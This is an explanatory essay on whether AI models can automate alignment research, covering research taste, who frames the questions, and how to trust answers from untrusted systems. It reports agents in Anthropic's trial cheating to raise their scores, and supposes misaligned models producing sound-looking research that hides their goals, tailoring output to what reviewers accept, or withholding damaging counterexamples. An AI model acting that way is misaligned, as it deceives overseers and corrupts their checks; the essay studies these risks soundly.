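A test closer to alignment gave a similar result. In August, Anthropic asked models to choose the better of two proposals for experiments in AI safety, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Other researchers would agree on about 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. Proposals for experiments are also probably easier to compare than two ways of defining a goal.

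*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse at matching concrete approaches. Agreement with published research is a doubtful standard for alignment theory. AFFINE's organisers think most of the field works on the less important questions, and a model that predicted the field perfectly would choose those questions too.

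### The people who frame the questions

AFFINE's organisers expect this pattern to last. They distinguish research within an accepted framework from the search for a framework. Developers can recognise good answers in the first kind of research and reward models for them, so models should keep improving faster at it. As proofs and experiments become easier to produce, progress will increasingly depend on the few people who understand the problem well enough to say what is worth proving. AFFINE considers this judgement the most useful skill to teach newcomers now. It has an interest in that conclusion because it runs seminars in this skill, but the results from Epoch and from Hall and Myers also lend it some support.

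How much the bottleneck matters depends on how researchers divide their time. Suppose a theorist spends 60% of her time on proofs and 40% on working out what to prove. If an AI did all the proofs instantly, she would work 2.5 times as fast, and no further improvement in its proofs would help. A team of such theorists that would otherwise need fifty years on average to solve alignment would then have a 39% chance of succeeding within ten years, up from 18%. If each theorist spent only 20% of her time on proofs, she would work 1.25 times as fast, and the team's chance would rise to 22%.

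Proving theorems and finding definitions may not be fully separate tasks, because a theorist often learns that a definition is wrong by proving that it implies something absurd. If an AI can find such a proof in an hour instead of a month, the theorist can try many more definitions.

Abram Demski's experience fits this more hopeful view. He reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, and that he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way. AFFINE's organisers added that Claude Fable was much better still at technical mathematics. These are impressions, and Demski didn't compare his output with and without the model. But he works on some of the least well-defined problems in the field, so his experience is better evidence than that of someone whose work resembles a benchmark. He also already knew which questions he wanted to answer,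 whereas a newcomer with the same model might produce many correct theorems that don't matter.

ARC's research should be easier to automate than Demski's, because a program can score an estimation algorithm within minutes. ARC and Resolution both plan to automate some of their research, and ARIA has made a related bet on frontier models.

### Trusting the answers

Pessimists object that people would be asking unaligned systems how to align them. A model with goals of its own might produce research that looks sound but leaves those goals in place. For a question like "what is manipulation?", only human judgement can check the model's answer, and people would be asking the model because they haven't been able to answer the question themselves. Bowkis and colleagues argued in 2026 that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's judgement is flawed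 and they miss the systems' mistakes.

This can go wrong even if the system has no hidden plan. The agents in Anthropic's trial cheated because cheating raised their score. Anthropic hopes that the volume of ideas might make up for models' lack of research taste, and adds that checking results could then become the main bottleneck. Volume does not help much if the checking is unreliable. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 definitions, of which ten are good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The reviewer will accept nine good definitions and about 100 bad ones. If the AI also learns what this reviewer finds convincing, the reviewer will accept more bad ones.

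Supporters of formal proof can reply that a proof is safe to accept from anyone. Suppose an AI claims that a sorting program always finishes. The program repeatedly swaps two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and the AI points out that each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one. A list of ten items has only 45 pairs, so the program must stop after at most 45 swaps. Finding the right quantity to count may take ingenuity, but anyone can check that each swap lowers it, whatever the AI's motives. Ammann's programme at ARIA relies on the same idea.

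This reply is strong for questions that already have a precise statement, but for the others it only narrows what people have to check. Ammann expects that as AIs produce more of the proofs, trust will rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Someone also has to confirm that a proof is about the system in use. A proof checker would have caught the error in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' early definition of a delicate argument, because that definition made their debate theorem false and no valid proof of it could have existed. If the definition had merely been unsuitable, the theorem might still have been true, and a checker would have accepted a valid proof of it.

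Untrusted AIs could still help with definitions by looking for counterexamples. Byrnes, for example, challenged Demski's test for agency with a brainwashed paperclip enthusiast who passes it. An AI could also produce many failure stories of the kind ARC once used to reject methods. A misaligned model might withhold the most damaging case, so finding no counterexample would be weak evidence for a definition. But people can usually judge a specific counterexample even if they could not have thought of it. This would help them discard bad definitions faster, though someone would still have to propose good ones.

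Anthropic's more ambitious suggestion is that if AI agents found much better ways to train a strong model from weak labels, the same methods could train AIs to judge vaguer research questions. Pessimists have good reason to doubt that this would be enough. In the April trial, a server checked the methods against the correct labels. Nobody has correct labels for what a goal is, so a model trained to recognise good answers to that question could be wrong without anyone being able to tell.
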